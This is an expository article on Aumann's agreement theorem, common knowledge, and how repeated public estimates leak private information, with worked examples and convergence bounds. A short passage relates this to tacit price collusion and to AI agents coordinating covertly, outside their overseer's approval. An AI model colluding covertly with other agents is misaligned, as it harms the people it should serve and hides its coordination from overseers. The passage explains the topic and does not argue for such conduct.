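# How Public Announcements Leak Private Information Between Learning Agents, and What That Means for Collusion

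## What a published estimate tells those who hear it

When an agent (a person, a firm or a computer program) publishes a probability, a forecast or a price, it also reveals something about the private evidence behind the figure. Listeners who know roughly how the agent reasons can work backwards from the figure to the evidence. When several agents keep publishing, each can learn things the others did not mean to share. Game theorists have studied this inference since the 1970s. It matters to competition authorities because published prices can help rival firms keep prices high together, and to people who run groups of AI agents because those agents may coordinate in ways nobody asked for.

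*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives an example with a coin of unknown bias. Two forecasters, here called Ann and Bob, start by treating every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. On that assumption, after h heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss lands heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Ann tosses once in private and gets heads, so her estimate is 2/3. Bob tosses once in private and gets tails, so his is 1/3. They tell each other only these estimates. Each estimate could have come from only one result, so both forecasters now know both tosses and revise their estimates to (1 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 1/2.

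In Aumann's second version, Ann and Bob each get several tosses, and neither knows how many the other had. Ann sees three heads and a tail, Bob sees one head and three tails, and the formula gives 4/6 and 2/6, the same 2/3 and 1/3 as before. Bob cannot tell whether Ann's 2/3 comes from one toss, four, or seven with five heads. He learns which way her evidence leans but not how much of it she has, and Aumann remarks that he may be inclined to give his own tosses more weight. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows", but here the summary leaves out the number of tosses.

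### States, priors and partitions

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang 2022) gives an example that shows every part of the general model. We can picture the example as a die rolled behind a screen. A state is one complete way things could be, so there are six states, 1 to 6. The common prior gives each state the probability that both agents assign it before either has any evidence, here 1/6. An agent's information partition divides the states into cells, and each agent then gets a clue that reveals only which of their cells contains the true state. Ann's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}. Bob's are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {6}.

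A posterior is the probability an agent gives an event after taking the clue into account. Bayes' rule fixes it:

p(A given the cell) = p(A and the cell) / p(the cell)

Let A be the event that the die shows 2 or 3. Bob's posterior for A is 1/2 if his cell is {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and 0 otherwise.

Bob now publicly announces "one half", meaning that every agent hears him and knows that every other agent does too. Everyone can rule out states 5 and 6, because in those states he would have said "zero". From any announced posterior, listeners can likewise rule out every state in which the speaker would have given a different figure.

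How much this helps Ann depends on her own clue. If the die shows 2, she already knew that it was 1, 2 or 3, and Bob's figure rules out none of those. If the die shows 4, she had narrowed it to 4 or 5, and now she knows the exact roll. She learns this from Bob's figure for A, even though her own probability for A was zero before he spoke and is still zero.

The model assumes that Ann knows Bob's partition, though not which cell he is in. Aumann defends this seemingly strong assumption by arguing that a full description of a state includes who learned what, so uncertainty about another agent's sources can be modeled by adding states. In the coin example with an unknown number of tosses, each state specifies how many tosses each forecaster saw.

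### Everyone knowing, and common knowledge

An event is mutual knowledge when every agent knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class of students who each arrive knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, although no student has learned anything new about the instructor.

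The extra layers can change what people do. In a puzzle from the same article, two diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each sees the other's face and not her own, so each already knows that at least one person is messy. The cook says so publicly and then rings a bell, which he will go on ringing until anyone messy has wiped her face. At the first ring neither moves. Each then reasons that the other, had she seen only clean faces, would have reached for a napkin at once, and at the second ring both do. Without the cook's remark, the other diner's stillness would have meant nothing. (It also follows that doing nothing in public can reveal as much as a statement.)

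The die example shows how to work out what is common knowledge. Suppose the roll is 4, and take the event "3 or more". Ann knows only that the roll is 4 or 5, so she knows the event is true. Bob knows only that it is 3 or 4, so he knows this too. But if the roll were 3, Ann would know only that it was 1, 2 or 3, and could not tell whether the event was true. Since Bob cannot rule out a 3, he does not know that Ann knows.

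We can find every state that such chains of doubt reach by starting at the true state, adding every state that shares one of Ann's cells with it, then adding every state that shares one of Bob's cells with any of those, and alternating between the two steps until neither adds a state. If the die shows 4, the reachable states are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An event is common knowledge at the true state exactly when it contains every reachable state, so the most precise event that is common knowledge here is "the roll was not a 6".

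### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if they are based on quite different evidence. He considered the mathematics trivial once the definitions are in place.

The proof for finite partitions takes a few lines. Let M be the set reachable from the true state, and suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for A is q₁ and Bob's is q₂. M consists of whole cells of Ann's partition, because the procedure above never stops partway through a cell. Her posterior must be q₁ in every one of those cells, or it would not be common knowledge. So for each such cell C,

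p(A and C) = q₁ · p(C)

Adding these equations over all of Ann's cells in M gives

p(A and M) = q₁ · p(M)

M also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition, so the same addition over his cells gives p(A and M) = q₂ · p(M). Since p(M) is greater than zero, q₁ = q₂. Ann's and Bob's figures are equal because both are the probability of A averaged over M.

The argument holds for any number of agents, as Leifer and Duarte (2022) show in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*. They also show that the agents' shared estimate equals the probability of the event given only what is common knowledge.

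Knowing each other's figures is not enough to make two people agree. Liang gives a numerical version of Aumann's own counterexample. There are four equally likely states. Ann's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, the event is "1 or 4", and the true state is 2. Ann's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Ann knows Bob's figure because both states she considers possible lie in his larger cell. Bob knows hers because she would say 1/2 in any state. The theorem allows them to disagree because Bob cannot rule out state 3, where Ann would hold {3, 4} and would not know whether his figure was 1/3 or 1. If Bob now announces his 1/3, he tells Ann nothing new, but both now know that state 4 is ruled out for both of them. When Ann then repeats her 1/2, Bob can rule out state 3, because she would have said 0 there once state 4 was excluded, and he moves to 1/2.

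Demski and Grognor's *The Aumann Game*, a page about a forum game in which players post and revise probabilities, lists the assumptions of Aumann's agreement theorem: common priors, common knowledge that everyone is honest, and common knowledge that everyone updates by Bayes' rule.

Ruling out states depends on the speaker being honest. Suppose Bob would say "one half" about the die even after seeing a 5. Ann, holding {4, 5}, hears "one half", removes 5 as before, and concludes that the roll was 4, even though it may have been 5. A false announcement can therefore make her certain of something untrue.

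The equation for each cell comes from Bayes' rule. Aumann doubted that people follow the rule, citing the work of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on systematic errors in judging probabilities. He also pointed out that two people who reason carefully may go on disagreeing if each suspects the other of such errors.

The common prior is the hardest of these assumptions to defend. If Ann and Bob start from different priors, the two sums in the proof use different values of p, and q₁ and q₂ need not be equal. The usual defence comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so any difference in opinion must come from a difference in evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the obvious reply, that this restates the assumption without giving a reason for it, and the reply seems right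 as far as it goes. Aumann thought the theorem might even count as evidence against Harsanyi, because many people respect each other's opinions and still disagree heartily. He did not think this evidence conclusive, since biased reasoning could explain the same disagreements. It is reasonable to assume a common prior for two people with a fresh coin, but much less obviously so for two analysts with different training or two AI models.

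When these conditions fail, equal posteriors are no longer guaranteed, but announcements are still informative. Even if Ann and Bob never agree, Ann can learn a great deal from Bob's figure if she has a fair idea of his prior and his habits.

### Measuring leakage

Demski and Grognor's page describes private knowledge as something that will "leak out" as players state their estimates. Leakage, accordingly, is what a listener can infer about an agent's private information from what that agent publishes. The standard measure is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. For private information X and announcement Y,

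I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

with the sum running over every pair of values that can occur. In the one-toss coin case, X is Ann's toss and Y is her published figure. Heads always goes with 2/3 and tails with 1/3, and each pair has probability 1/2, so

I = ½ · log₂(½ / (½ · ½)) + ½ · log₂(½ / (½ · ½)) = 1 bit

That is everything there was to learn about her toss. If Ann had published 1/2 regardless of what she saw, X and Y would be independent, each logarithm would be log₂ 1 = 0, and she would leak nothing, but her forecast would also be useless. An honest estimate is useful only because it depends on the evidence, and that dependence also reveals information about the evidence.

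In the die example, Bob's clue carries about 1.92 bits, and his announcement about "2 or 3" leaks about 0.92 of them. Exactly one bit stays private because either announcement, "one half" or "zero", leaves two equally likely cells.

Mutual information is an average, so it can hide how much a listener learns in a particular case. Suppose Ann has her own clue about the roll when she hears Bob's figure. If her clue is {1, 2, 3} or {6}, she learns nothing more about the roll. If it is {4, 5}, which happens a third of the time, she learns the exact roll and gains one bit. Her average gain is therefore a third of a bit. An outsider with no clue gains more on average from the same figure, 0.92 bits, but never learns the exact roll. Mutual information also measures what a listener could infer, so an inattentive listener will learn less.

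### Collusion, and why shared facts fall short of it

Collusion is coordination among agents for their joint benefit, against the interest of those they should serve or compete for. *Algorithms and Collusion*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) prepared for a discussion in June 2017, describes it as a strategy by which competing firms maximise their joint profit, possibly at consumers' expense. The paper distinguishes explicit collusion, which rests on a written or spoken agreement, from tacit collusion, in which firms watch and react to one another and keep prices up without a stated agreement. Tacit collusion typically arises where there are few sellers and prices are easy to see.

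Definitions of collusion are less settled for AI agents. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) relays a common three-part test: secret agreement, intention, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense. It also relays an argument that the first two parts should be dropped, because the harm is the same whether or not the collusion is secret and because it is unclear whether artificial systems have intentions. It adds a requirement that the agents communicate, explicitly or implicitly, since otherwise they are only coordinating or cooperating. This requirement need not exclude tacit collusion, because a posted price can be implicit communication when a rival reads and responds to it.

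Covert coordination is coordination that the agents' overseer has not approved and that nobody has disclosed to the overseer. It overlaps with collusion, but either can occur without the other. Two software agents may covertly divide a job between them without harming anyone, and two petrol stations can collude tacitly even though they post their prices on roadside signs.

Aumann's theorem concerns what agents believe and does not imply that they will collude. Two sellers can hold identical beliefs about next month's demand and still compete fiercely. Suppose each earns 10 a month if both keep prices high and 5 if both cut them, while a seller who cuts alone earns 15 and leaves the other with 2. Agreeing about demand does not remove the extra 5 from cutting alone. According to the OECD, firms that want to sustain the high price need a common policy, a way to monitor whether everyone follows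 it, and a way to punish those who do not. If the rival responds to a cut by lowering its own price for the next two months, the seller who cut first gains 5 once and then loses 5 twice, so the cut is no longer profitable. Shared estimates can help the sellers settle on a price, but the threat of punishment depends on each seeing what the other charged, which published prices make possible.

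## How two agents draw out each other's information by repeating their estimates

Aumann's theorem assumes that two people's estimates are already common knowledge and does not explain how they might become so. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how this can happen. If two agents share a prior, each has a partition with finitely many cells, and they keep telling each other their current estimates, the estimates eventually become equal and stay equal.

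Ann publicly announces her posterior for some event. Bob strikes out every state in which she would have announced a different figure, recomputes his own posterior from the states he has left, and announces that. Ann does the same with his figure, and they go on taking turns. In symbols, let a(ω) be the posterior Ann would announce in state ω, and let Q(ω) be the cell Bob would hold there. After her announcement his cell becomes

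Q′(ω) = Q(ω) ∩ {ω′ : a(ω′) = a(ω)}

which contains the states that he already thought possible and in which Ann would have said exactly what she said.

Both agents can do this calculation for every state, including states that one of them privately knows to be false, so they can keep the same public list of states that no announcement has yet ruled out. At any moment, an agent knows that the true state is one of those in her original cell that are still on the list.

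### An example with nine states

In this example, the states 1 to 9 are equally likely, and the event is "3 or 4". Ann's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Bob's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The true state is 1, so Ann knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, and Bob knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Liang works through this case with both agents announcing at once, but here they take turns, starting with Ann.

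| Announcement | What the speaker would say in each remaining cell | States ruled out | Public list afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann: 1/3 | 1/3 in {1, 2, 3}, 1/3 in {4, 5, 6}, 0 in {7, 8, 9} | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 1/2 in {1, 2, 3, 4}, 0 in {5, 6} | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 1/3 in {1, 2, 3}, 1 in {4} | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | 1/3 in {1, 2, 3} | none | 1 to 3 |

The first two announcements tell the listeners nothing new about the state. Bob already knew that it was not 7, 8 or 9, and Ann already knew that it was not 5 or 6. But the shorter list changes what Ann would say if she held {4, 5, 6}. At the start she would have said 1/3. Once Bob's announcement has ruled out 5 and 6, she would know that the state was 4 and say 1. So when she says 1/3 a second time, Bob can rule out state 4, which he could not do after her first 1/3, and he lowers his estimate from 1/2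 to 1/3.

If the true state had been 4, the first two estimates would still have been 1/3 and 1/2. Ann would then have said 1, and Bob would have said 1 right after her.

The order of speaking affects how long agreement takes. If Bob goes first, his 1/2 rules out states 5 to 9 at once, Ann's first 1/3 rules out 4, and they agree one announcement sooner. If they announce simultaneously, as in Liang's version, both repeat their opening estimates in the second round, which would appear uninformative to someone reading the record. Bob changes his estimate only in the third round.

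Bob needs to notice the repetition here, because he would stay at 1/2 forever if he paid attention only to changes. But Aumann's result does not need perfect reasoners. In a paper first circulated in 1989, Geanakoplos shows that some agents who make mistakes in processing information still cannot agree to disagree, provided, among other things, that they never rule out the true state.

### Why the exchange has to end

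Ann's announcement depends only on her cell, so if it rules out any state, it rules out everything left in at least one of her cells. If she began with n₁ cells, she can make at most n₁ − 1 such announcements, because the cell containing the true state is never ruled out. Similarly, Bob can make at most n₂ − 1 if he began with n₂ cells.

Uninformative announcements cannot prolong the exchange by much. Suppose Bob's figure rules out nothing. The public list is then just as Ann's last announcement left it, and she would give that same figure again in every state still on it. Her next announcement rules out nothing either, and nor does any later one. Only the opening announcement can rule out nothing and still have an informative one after it, because nobody has spoken before it. So the last informative announcement comes at the latest in position

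1 + (n₁ − 1) + (n₂ − 1) = n₁ + n₂ − 1

and the exchange settles in fewer than n₁ + n₂ steps, which is the bound Liang reports. In the nine-state example the bound allows five announcements, and Ann and Bob need three.

*No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) uses a proof by contradiction to show that the two figures are equal when the list stops shrinking. If Ann would announce different figures in two of the remaining states, her next announcement would shorten the list, so it would not have stopped shrinking. Her figure is therefore the same in every remaining state, and so is Bob's, which makes both figures common knowledge. By Aumann's theorem they are equal. The theorem still applies after the earlier announcements because a common prior remains common as long as everyone updates by Bayes' rule. In the example, both figures are the probability of "3 or 4" given {1, 2, 3}. This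 shared estimate need not be the one they would reach by pooling their evidence.

According to *Learning to agree over large state spaces* (2021), Bacharach and Cave later found that the agents can announce the output of any rule, not just probabilities, if the rule satisfies a condition close to the sure-thing principle. Roughly, if the rule gives the same answer in two separate cells, it must also give that answer when the agent knows only that the true state is in one of the two. A decision to buy or sell can meet this condition. With infinitely many states, there is no longer a bound on the number of steps, but Nielsen proved in 1984 that the two estimates still converge with probability one.

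Real listeners may also hear the figures imperfectly. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, bound the disagreement that can then remain. Let X be the quantity the agents are estimating, and let ε be the most variance that remains, in the long run, in either agent's knowledge of the other's estimate. Then

expected squared gap between the final estimates ≤ 2 · √(ε · Var(X))

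For an event with a prior of 1/2, Var(X) is 1/4 and the right-hand side is √ε. If each agent knows the other's figure to within about one percentage point, ε is 0.0001, and the typical gap (the square root of the expected squared gap) is at most ten points. This guarantee is weaker than one might hope, given how accurately each agent knows the other's figure, but the actual gap may be far smaller.

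Joint action can break down more easily than agreement. In Ariel Rubinstein's email game, which Liang also presents, two agents gain if both take a bold action instead of a safe one in the right circumstances, but an agent who takes the bold action alone loses. Only one of them observes the circumstances. That agent's computer sends the news to the other's, and the computers then automatically confirm every message they receive, though any message may be lost. If the informed agent plays safe in the wrong circumstances, in equilibrium both always play safe, however many messages get through. Two firms that have nearly agreed on a forecast may therefore still be unable to act on it together.

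### Long stretches with no visible change

Ann repeats herself once in the nine-state example. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that, for any number n, two agents can repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n.

A smaller example adapted from *Rational Dialogues* shows how such delays arise. The rows below are Ann's cells and the columns are Bob's. The event is true in states marked "yes" and false in states marked "no", and the numbers are chances out of 80. The true state is the "yes" in the top left corner.

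| | Bob's cell 1 | Bob's cell 2 | Bob's cell 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann's cell 1 | yes 9, no 3 | – | no 24 |
| Ann's cell 2 | – | yes 3 | no 9 |
| Ann's cell 3 | no 24 | yes 8 | – |

Ann says 1/4. She would say the same in any row (9 out of 36, 3 out of 12, 8 out of 32), so Bob learns nothing. Bob also says 1/4, which is 9 out of 36 in his first column. He would have said 1 in his second column and 0 in his third, so his answer rules out both columns. Ann now knows that the state is in the top left corner, and she raises her estimate to 9/12, or 3/4. Bob then raises his to 3/4 as well.

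Both agents said 1/4 before either estimate changed, so equal estimates don't yet mean the agents have reached the agreement this process requires. Adding more rows and columns of the same kind to the table delays the change. The paper's version has five of each, and the agents say 1/4 four times in a row before Ann says 3/4. Each 1/4 after the first rules out states in which the speaker would have been certain by then.

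Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis use the same method to prove that any finite sequence of alternating estimates could be the start of an exchange between two rational agents with a common prior, as long as each agent immediately accepts a 0 or 1 from the other. They work backwards from the final estimate. To put a new opening estimate in front of an existing exchange, they add two states to each of the first speaker's cells, one where the event is true and one where it is false. They choose the probabilities of these states so that she would announce the desired estimate whichever cell she held, so her announcement reveals nothing. They put all the added true states into one new cell of the other agent's and all the added false states into another. Any reply from the other agent except 0 or 1 then rules out every added state, and the old exchange goes on as before.

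An expert is an agent whose estimate would not change if she learned everything the other agent knows. Such an expert can repeat 3/4 throughout while a student says 1/4 twice and then 3/4. If silence is read as repetition, a recording of one person changing her mind could be one side of a conversation with a silent expert.

*Market Crashes Without External Shocks* (Hart and Tauman, 2004) applies the idea to a market. Day after day, one trader buys and another sells. They exchange no messages and get no outside news, but each learns from seeing the other trade as usual. Eventually one of them has ruled out enough possibilities to switch sides, and the market crashes. A long record of steady prices or forecasts is therefore poor evidence that the parties have stopped learning from each other.

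### Agents who already agree can still learn

The agents may also start with the same estimate. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Ann and Bob each see one of the two flips, chosen independently at random. Each knows which flip they saw but not which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both put the probability that the coin is biased towards heads at 90%.

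Ann announces her 90%, and Bob learns that she saw heads. There is an even chance that she saw the same flip as he did, in which case her figure adds nothing, and an even chance that she saw the other one. If the coin favours heads, the probability that she would see heads, given that he did, is ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.9 = 0.95. If it favours tails, the probability is ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.55. Bob's new estimate is

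(0.9 · 0.95) / (0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.55) ≈ 0.94

If he had seen tails, he would now say 50%. When he says 94%, Ann learns that he saw heads too, and she also moves to 94%.

Each agent uses the other's estimate as evidence of what the other saw, rather than averaging the two estimates. Two agents who both say 90% can therefore move to 94%, which averaging could not produce. The two coin-tossers who moved from 2/3 and 1/3 to 1/2 reasoned the same way, although their result happens to equal the average.

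### If one agent lies

When agents repeat their estimates, one can learn from the other's honest estimate and then lie. In the nine-state example, if the true state is 4, Ann holds {4, 5, 6}. She honestly says 1/3, Bob honestly says 1/2, and she now knows that the event is certain. If she falsely says 1/3 again, Bob rules out state 4, the true one, and settles on 1/3. He cannot detect the lie from the record, because honest agents would make the same announcements in state 1.

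Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2021), in *Monologues, Dialogues, and Common Priors*, explain when it is reasonable to assume that agents are truthful. If each agent faces a decision whose outcome depends only on whether the event is true, the two are not competing, and both benefit from sharing what they know. A false estimate would also distort the other agent's later replies, which depend on it. This second reason to be truthful is weak near the end of an exchange. In the example, Ann lies after Bob's last useful reply, when only the absence of rivalry would give her a reason not to.

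### If the priors differ

If the agents have different priors, they can exchange the same information as before and still disagree. Suppose that in the nine-state example Bob thinks state 3 is twice as likely as each of the others, Ann still thinks all nine are equally likely, and each knows the other's prior. Ann says 1/3. Bob, holding {1, 2, 3, 4}, now says 3/5, which rules out 5 and 6 just as his 1/2 did before. Ann repeats 1/3, which rules out 4. Both now know the state is 1, 2 or 3, but Ann's estimate is 1/3 and Bob's is 1/2, and further announcements won't change either estimate.

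Could an observer tell from the figures alone that two agents lack a common prior? Di Tillio and colleagues found an exact test, but it needs an endless record. The observer makes a single sequence by choosing, at each stage, either Ann's figure or Bob's. Two agents with a common prior differ only in what they have seen, so every such sequence should look like one person learning. For a sequence p₁, p₂, … the authors add up

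max{ pₖ₊₁/pₖ , (1 − pₖ₊₁)/(1 − pₖ) } − 1

over all k. Leaving aside outcomes of probability zero, one learner with a fixed prior always produces a finite total. If Ann says 2/3 for ever and Bob says 1/3 for ever, each of them alone gives a total of zero. But the sequence that alternates between them adds 1 at every step, so the total is infinite and they cannot share a prior. Any finite record passes the test. Without a common prior, on the other hand, any two sequences that could each come from a single learner can occur together.

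Stephen Morris and Faruk Gul, among others, reject Harsanyi's defence of the common prior. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) offers an argument that assumes only that each agent's beliefs are internally consistent.

He asks what an agent should believe about where her prior came from. Imagine a time before she knew which priors nature would hand out, and call her probabilities at that point her pre-prior, q. Hanson requires that learning the priors should take her from q to the prior she in fact received:

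q(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

Here E is any event, p₁ to pₙ are the agents' priors, and pᵢ is her own. He calls this condition pre-rationality.

Suppose Ann and her brother Bob have the same information about a new business. She gives it a 0.7 chance of success and he gives it 0.3, and both attribute the difference to a gene for optimism that she inherited and he did not. Under Hanson's condition, Ann's pre-prior must give success a 0.7 chance when the genes are assigned as they actually were, and a 0.3 chance when the siblings' genes are swapped. But under the ordinary rules of inheritance, which sibling gets the gene is unrelated to the business's prospects, so success should be equally likely in both cases. Ann therefore cannot accept those rules, satisfy the condition and keep her 0.7. To keep it while satisfying the condition, she would have to believe that she tends to get the optimistic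 gene when optimism is warranted, and that Bob's gene adds no information once she knows her own. The paper's title summarizes the general result that people whose priors differ must also disagree about where those priors came from.

The computer scientist Wei Dai objected with the example of a robot whose programmer flips a coin to decide whether it will expect other coins to land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Pre-rationality would require the robot to treat the programmer's flip as evidence about those other coins, which it plainly is not. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a forum post on the exchange, quotes Hanson's answer that he does not assume a rational creator and only wants agents to consider how they came to be. On the post's reading, a person who learns about the optimism gene should move towards the average of the species, and what remains of her prior can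 then satisfy the condition. This seems a fair answer for the siblings, but it helps less with the robot, which breaks no law of probability and has no obvious average to move towards.

Wei Dai's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Hanson describes the pre-rational state but gives no method for reaching it from a prior that isn't pre-rational. Hanson replied that a procedure for becoming rational from any starting point is too much to ask for at once, and that one can collect constraints one at a time. The post's author, who shares Hanson's intuitions, responded that the robot is not just any starting point, since it already reasons correctly by ordinary standards. The author also doubts that a rule about pre-priors can constrain an agent that has no pre-prior. A commenter questioned moving to the average prior, because lacking a reason to think one's own prior is better than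 other people's doesn't give one a reason to think the average is better than one's own.

The argument has had little testing in print. Twelve years after the paper was published, Hanson wrote in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that journals had rejected it eight times and that Google Scholar listed 17 citations. Even if the argument is sound, it concerns what agents ought to believe, and two forecasters who have never adjusted for the accidents of their upbringing or training may still have different priors.

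## How fast larger groups converge, and what slows them

The bound of n₁ + n₂ − 1 announcements grows with the number of cells in the two agents' partitions. If Ann and Bob each know the answers to twenty private yes-or-no questions, each has 2²⁰ cells, and the bound is about two million. *The Complexity of Agreement* proves that if two agents only need to agree approximately, with high probability, the number of messages they need does not depend on how much either of them knows. This is nearly the opposite of Aaronson's initial conjecture that honest, rational people might go on disagreeing because reaching agreement would take an absurdly long conversation.

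### Two agents who only need to be close

Two agents (ε, δ)-agree when the probability, under their common prior, that their estimates differ by more than ε is at most δ. In Aaronson's theorem, Ann and Bob take turns announcing their full estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an event. They (ε, δ)-agree after at most

1/(δε²)

messages.

The proof starts from a fact about Bayesian listeners. Suppose Bob gives a 5% chance to useful quantum computers by 2050, and Ann tells him that she gives it 90%. If they share a prior, Ann should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. It may come out at 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she has no reason to expect it to fall short of hers. (Aaronson remarks on how unlike a human argument this is.)

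So Bob's new estimate equals Ann's plus a deviation that averages zero. Adding such a deviation raises the average square by exactly the average squared deviation:

average of (Bob's new estimate)² = average of (Ann's estimate)² + average of (gap between them)²

where the averages run over all states, weighted by the prior. If Ann says 0.5 and Bob's reply is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, for example, the average square goes from 0.25 to (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26, a rise of 0.1². As long as the two still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². Estimates between 0 and 1 cannot have an average square above 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

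Because a full estimate might take very many digits to write down, Aaronson gives a version with two-bit messages. Ann and Bob imagine an eavesdropper, Charlie, who shares their prior and hears every message but has no evidence of his own, so both can work out his current estimate. Each speaker says only "high", "low" or "medium", according to whether her estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, more than ε/4 below it, or within ε/4 of it. This still takes on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, so for a fixed δ the agents exchange on the order of 1/ε² bits.

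For ε = 0.1, 1/ε² is 100, and for ε = 0.01 it is 10,000. These figures leave out constants and the factor 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, the theorem for full estimates gives an upper bound of 2,000 messages in the first case and 200,000 in the second. The two-bit proof has a constant of 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce, and this raises the bound in the first case to about six million messages. The formula is therefore a better guide to scaling than to the length of any actual conversation. The bound grows about a hundredfold when the agents need ten times the accuracy, but it does not grow when they have twice the private knowledge.

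Some exchanges do come close to the limit. Let Ann hold private numbers x₁, x₂, … and Bob y₁, y₂, …, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let the quantity in question be

1/2 + 2ε · (x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + …)

cut off at 0 and 1. Ann's first estimate reveals x₁. Bob can now evaluate x₁y₁, which moves his estimate 2ε away from hers. His reply reveals y₁, Ann can evaluate y₁x₂, and she moves 2ε away from him. Each message settles one disagreement and opens another, and the exchange lasts for almost 1/ε² messages.

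Ann and Bob could do much better here by sending less exact messages. In Aaronson's protocol, each sends one message listing a few of their numbers, and each number is more likely than the one before to be replaced by a random one. The remaining gap is then a sum of many small terms of random sign, which mostly cancel. These two messages are enough, and their length depends on δ but not on ε. So announcing exact estimates every time is not always the quickest way to agree. When Aaronson wrote, nobody had shown that any case requires more than on the order of log(1/ε) bits under the best protocol. For ε = 0.01, that is about 7 bits, while the upper bound is 10,000.

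The number of bits Ann and Bob need to exchange does not depend on what they know, even though approximating a random function of two private n-bit inputs takes on the order of n bits. Ann and Bob only have to match each other, which they can do while most of their evidence stays private and their shared estimate is poor. The theorem guarantees only that, under their prior, both agents expect at the start to agree soon. If the truth lies among states that both consider vanishingly unlikely, they may talk for far longer, and Aaronson conjectured that in some cases any protocol that had to work in every state would need a number of bits proportional to n.

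### Networks

In larger groups, agents may hear only their neighbours. Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki showed in 1990 that such agents can still reach agreement. In their model, each agent sends its current estimate to particular others over one-way links, and all the estimates become equal after finitely many messages. The theorem assumes a common prior and Bayesian updating. It also requires that a chain of links leads from every agent to every other, and that every link keeps being used. Each agent must also know the network and the schedule to work out what a neighbour's estimate implies.

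Mossel and Tamuz (2017), in *Opinion exchange dynamics*, explain why the estimates must eventually meet. An agent can always copy a neighbour, so in the long run its estimate is at least as accurate as the neighbour's. Applying this comparison along the links around the network and back shows that everyone is equally accurate. If two neighbours still differed, the average of their estimates would be more accurate than either (by squared error), and an agent who could see both would already be using it.

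Aaronson also bounded the time this takes. In his schedule, estimates travel outward from one agent to all the others, then back again, over and over. Every pair of agents (ε, δ)-agrees after on the order of

N · d² / (δε²)

messages, where N is the number of agents and d, the network's diameter, is the largest number of links that separates any two of them. The square comes from the way a disagreement spreads out. If two distant agents differ by some amount, the chain between them has at most 2d links, so at least one link joins neighbours who differ by at least 1/(2d) of that amount, and progress depends on the square of the gap. For 100 agents who all talk through one hub, d is 2 and N · d² is 400. For 100 agents in a ring with links in both directions, d is 50 and N · d² is 250,000. So the shape of the network can matter more than the number of agents in it.

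### When the shared estimate is the pooled estimate

If the agents' evidence is conditionally independent, the estimate they all reach is the pooled estimate, which is the probability they would assign after seeing all the evidence. Conditional independence means that once we know whether the event is true, seeing one agent's evidence doesn't help us predict another's. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2013) proved this result in *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*, and it holds whatever process leads the agents to agree.

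An agent's weight of evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its evidence is if the event is true than if it is false. When the agents' evidence is conditionally independent, their weights add up, and the pooled estimate rises with the total. Ann's estimate is her expectation of the pooled estimate. Across all the cases in which the group settles on a particular figure, her estimate is that figure whatever her weight, so her weight is uncorrelated with the pooled estimate. The same is true of everyone else's weight, and so of the total. Since the pooled estimate rises with the total, the two can be uncorrelated only if the total doesn't vary across these cases. The shared figure therefore determines the total weight, and with it the pooled estimate.

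Consider​ing three agents in a line, Ann and Carol each talk only to Bob. The event has a prior probability of 1/2, and each agent has a private clue that is right three times in four. Ann and Carol each get a yes and Bob gets a no, so Ann and Carol announce 3/4 and Bob announces 1/4. Bob's announcement cancels Ann's own clue, so she moves to 1/2, as does Carol. Bob infers two yeses against his no and moves to 3/4. When he announces this, Ann can infer that Carol, whom she never hears, had a yes, and she returns to 3/4. Carol does the same by inferring Ann's clue. All three now hold the estimate they would have reached by pooling their clues.

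The condition fails when evidence overlaps. In the earlier example of the coin flipped twice, Ann and Bob, who might have seen the same flip, settled at 94%. If they had told each other which flip they saw, they would have ended at either 90% or about 99%.

### Averaging instead of inferring

Ann's inference about Carol required her to know the network and to reconstruct Bob's reasoning. In a much simpler model, which Morris DeGroot introduced in 1974, each agent announces a number to its neighbours and then replaces it with a weighted average of its own number and theirs. If the weights stay fixed and everyone is connected, Mossel and Tamuz show, all the numbers converge to

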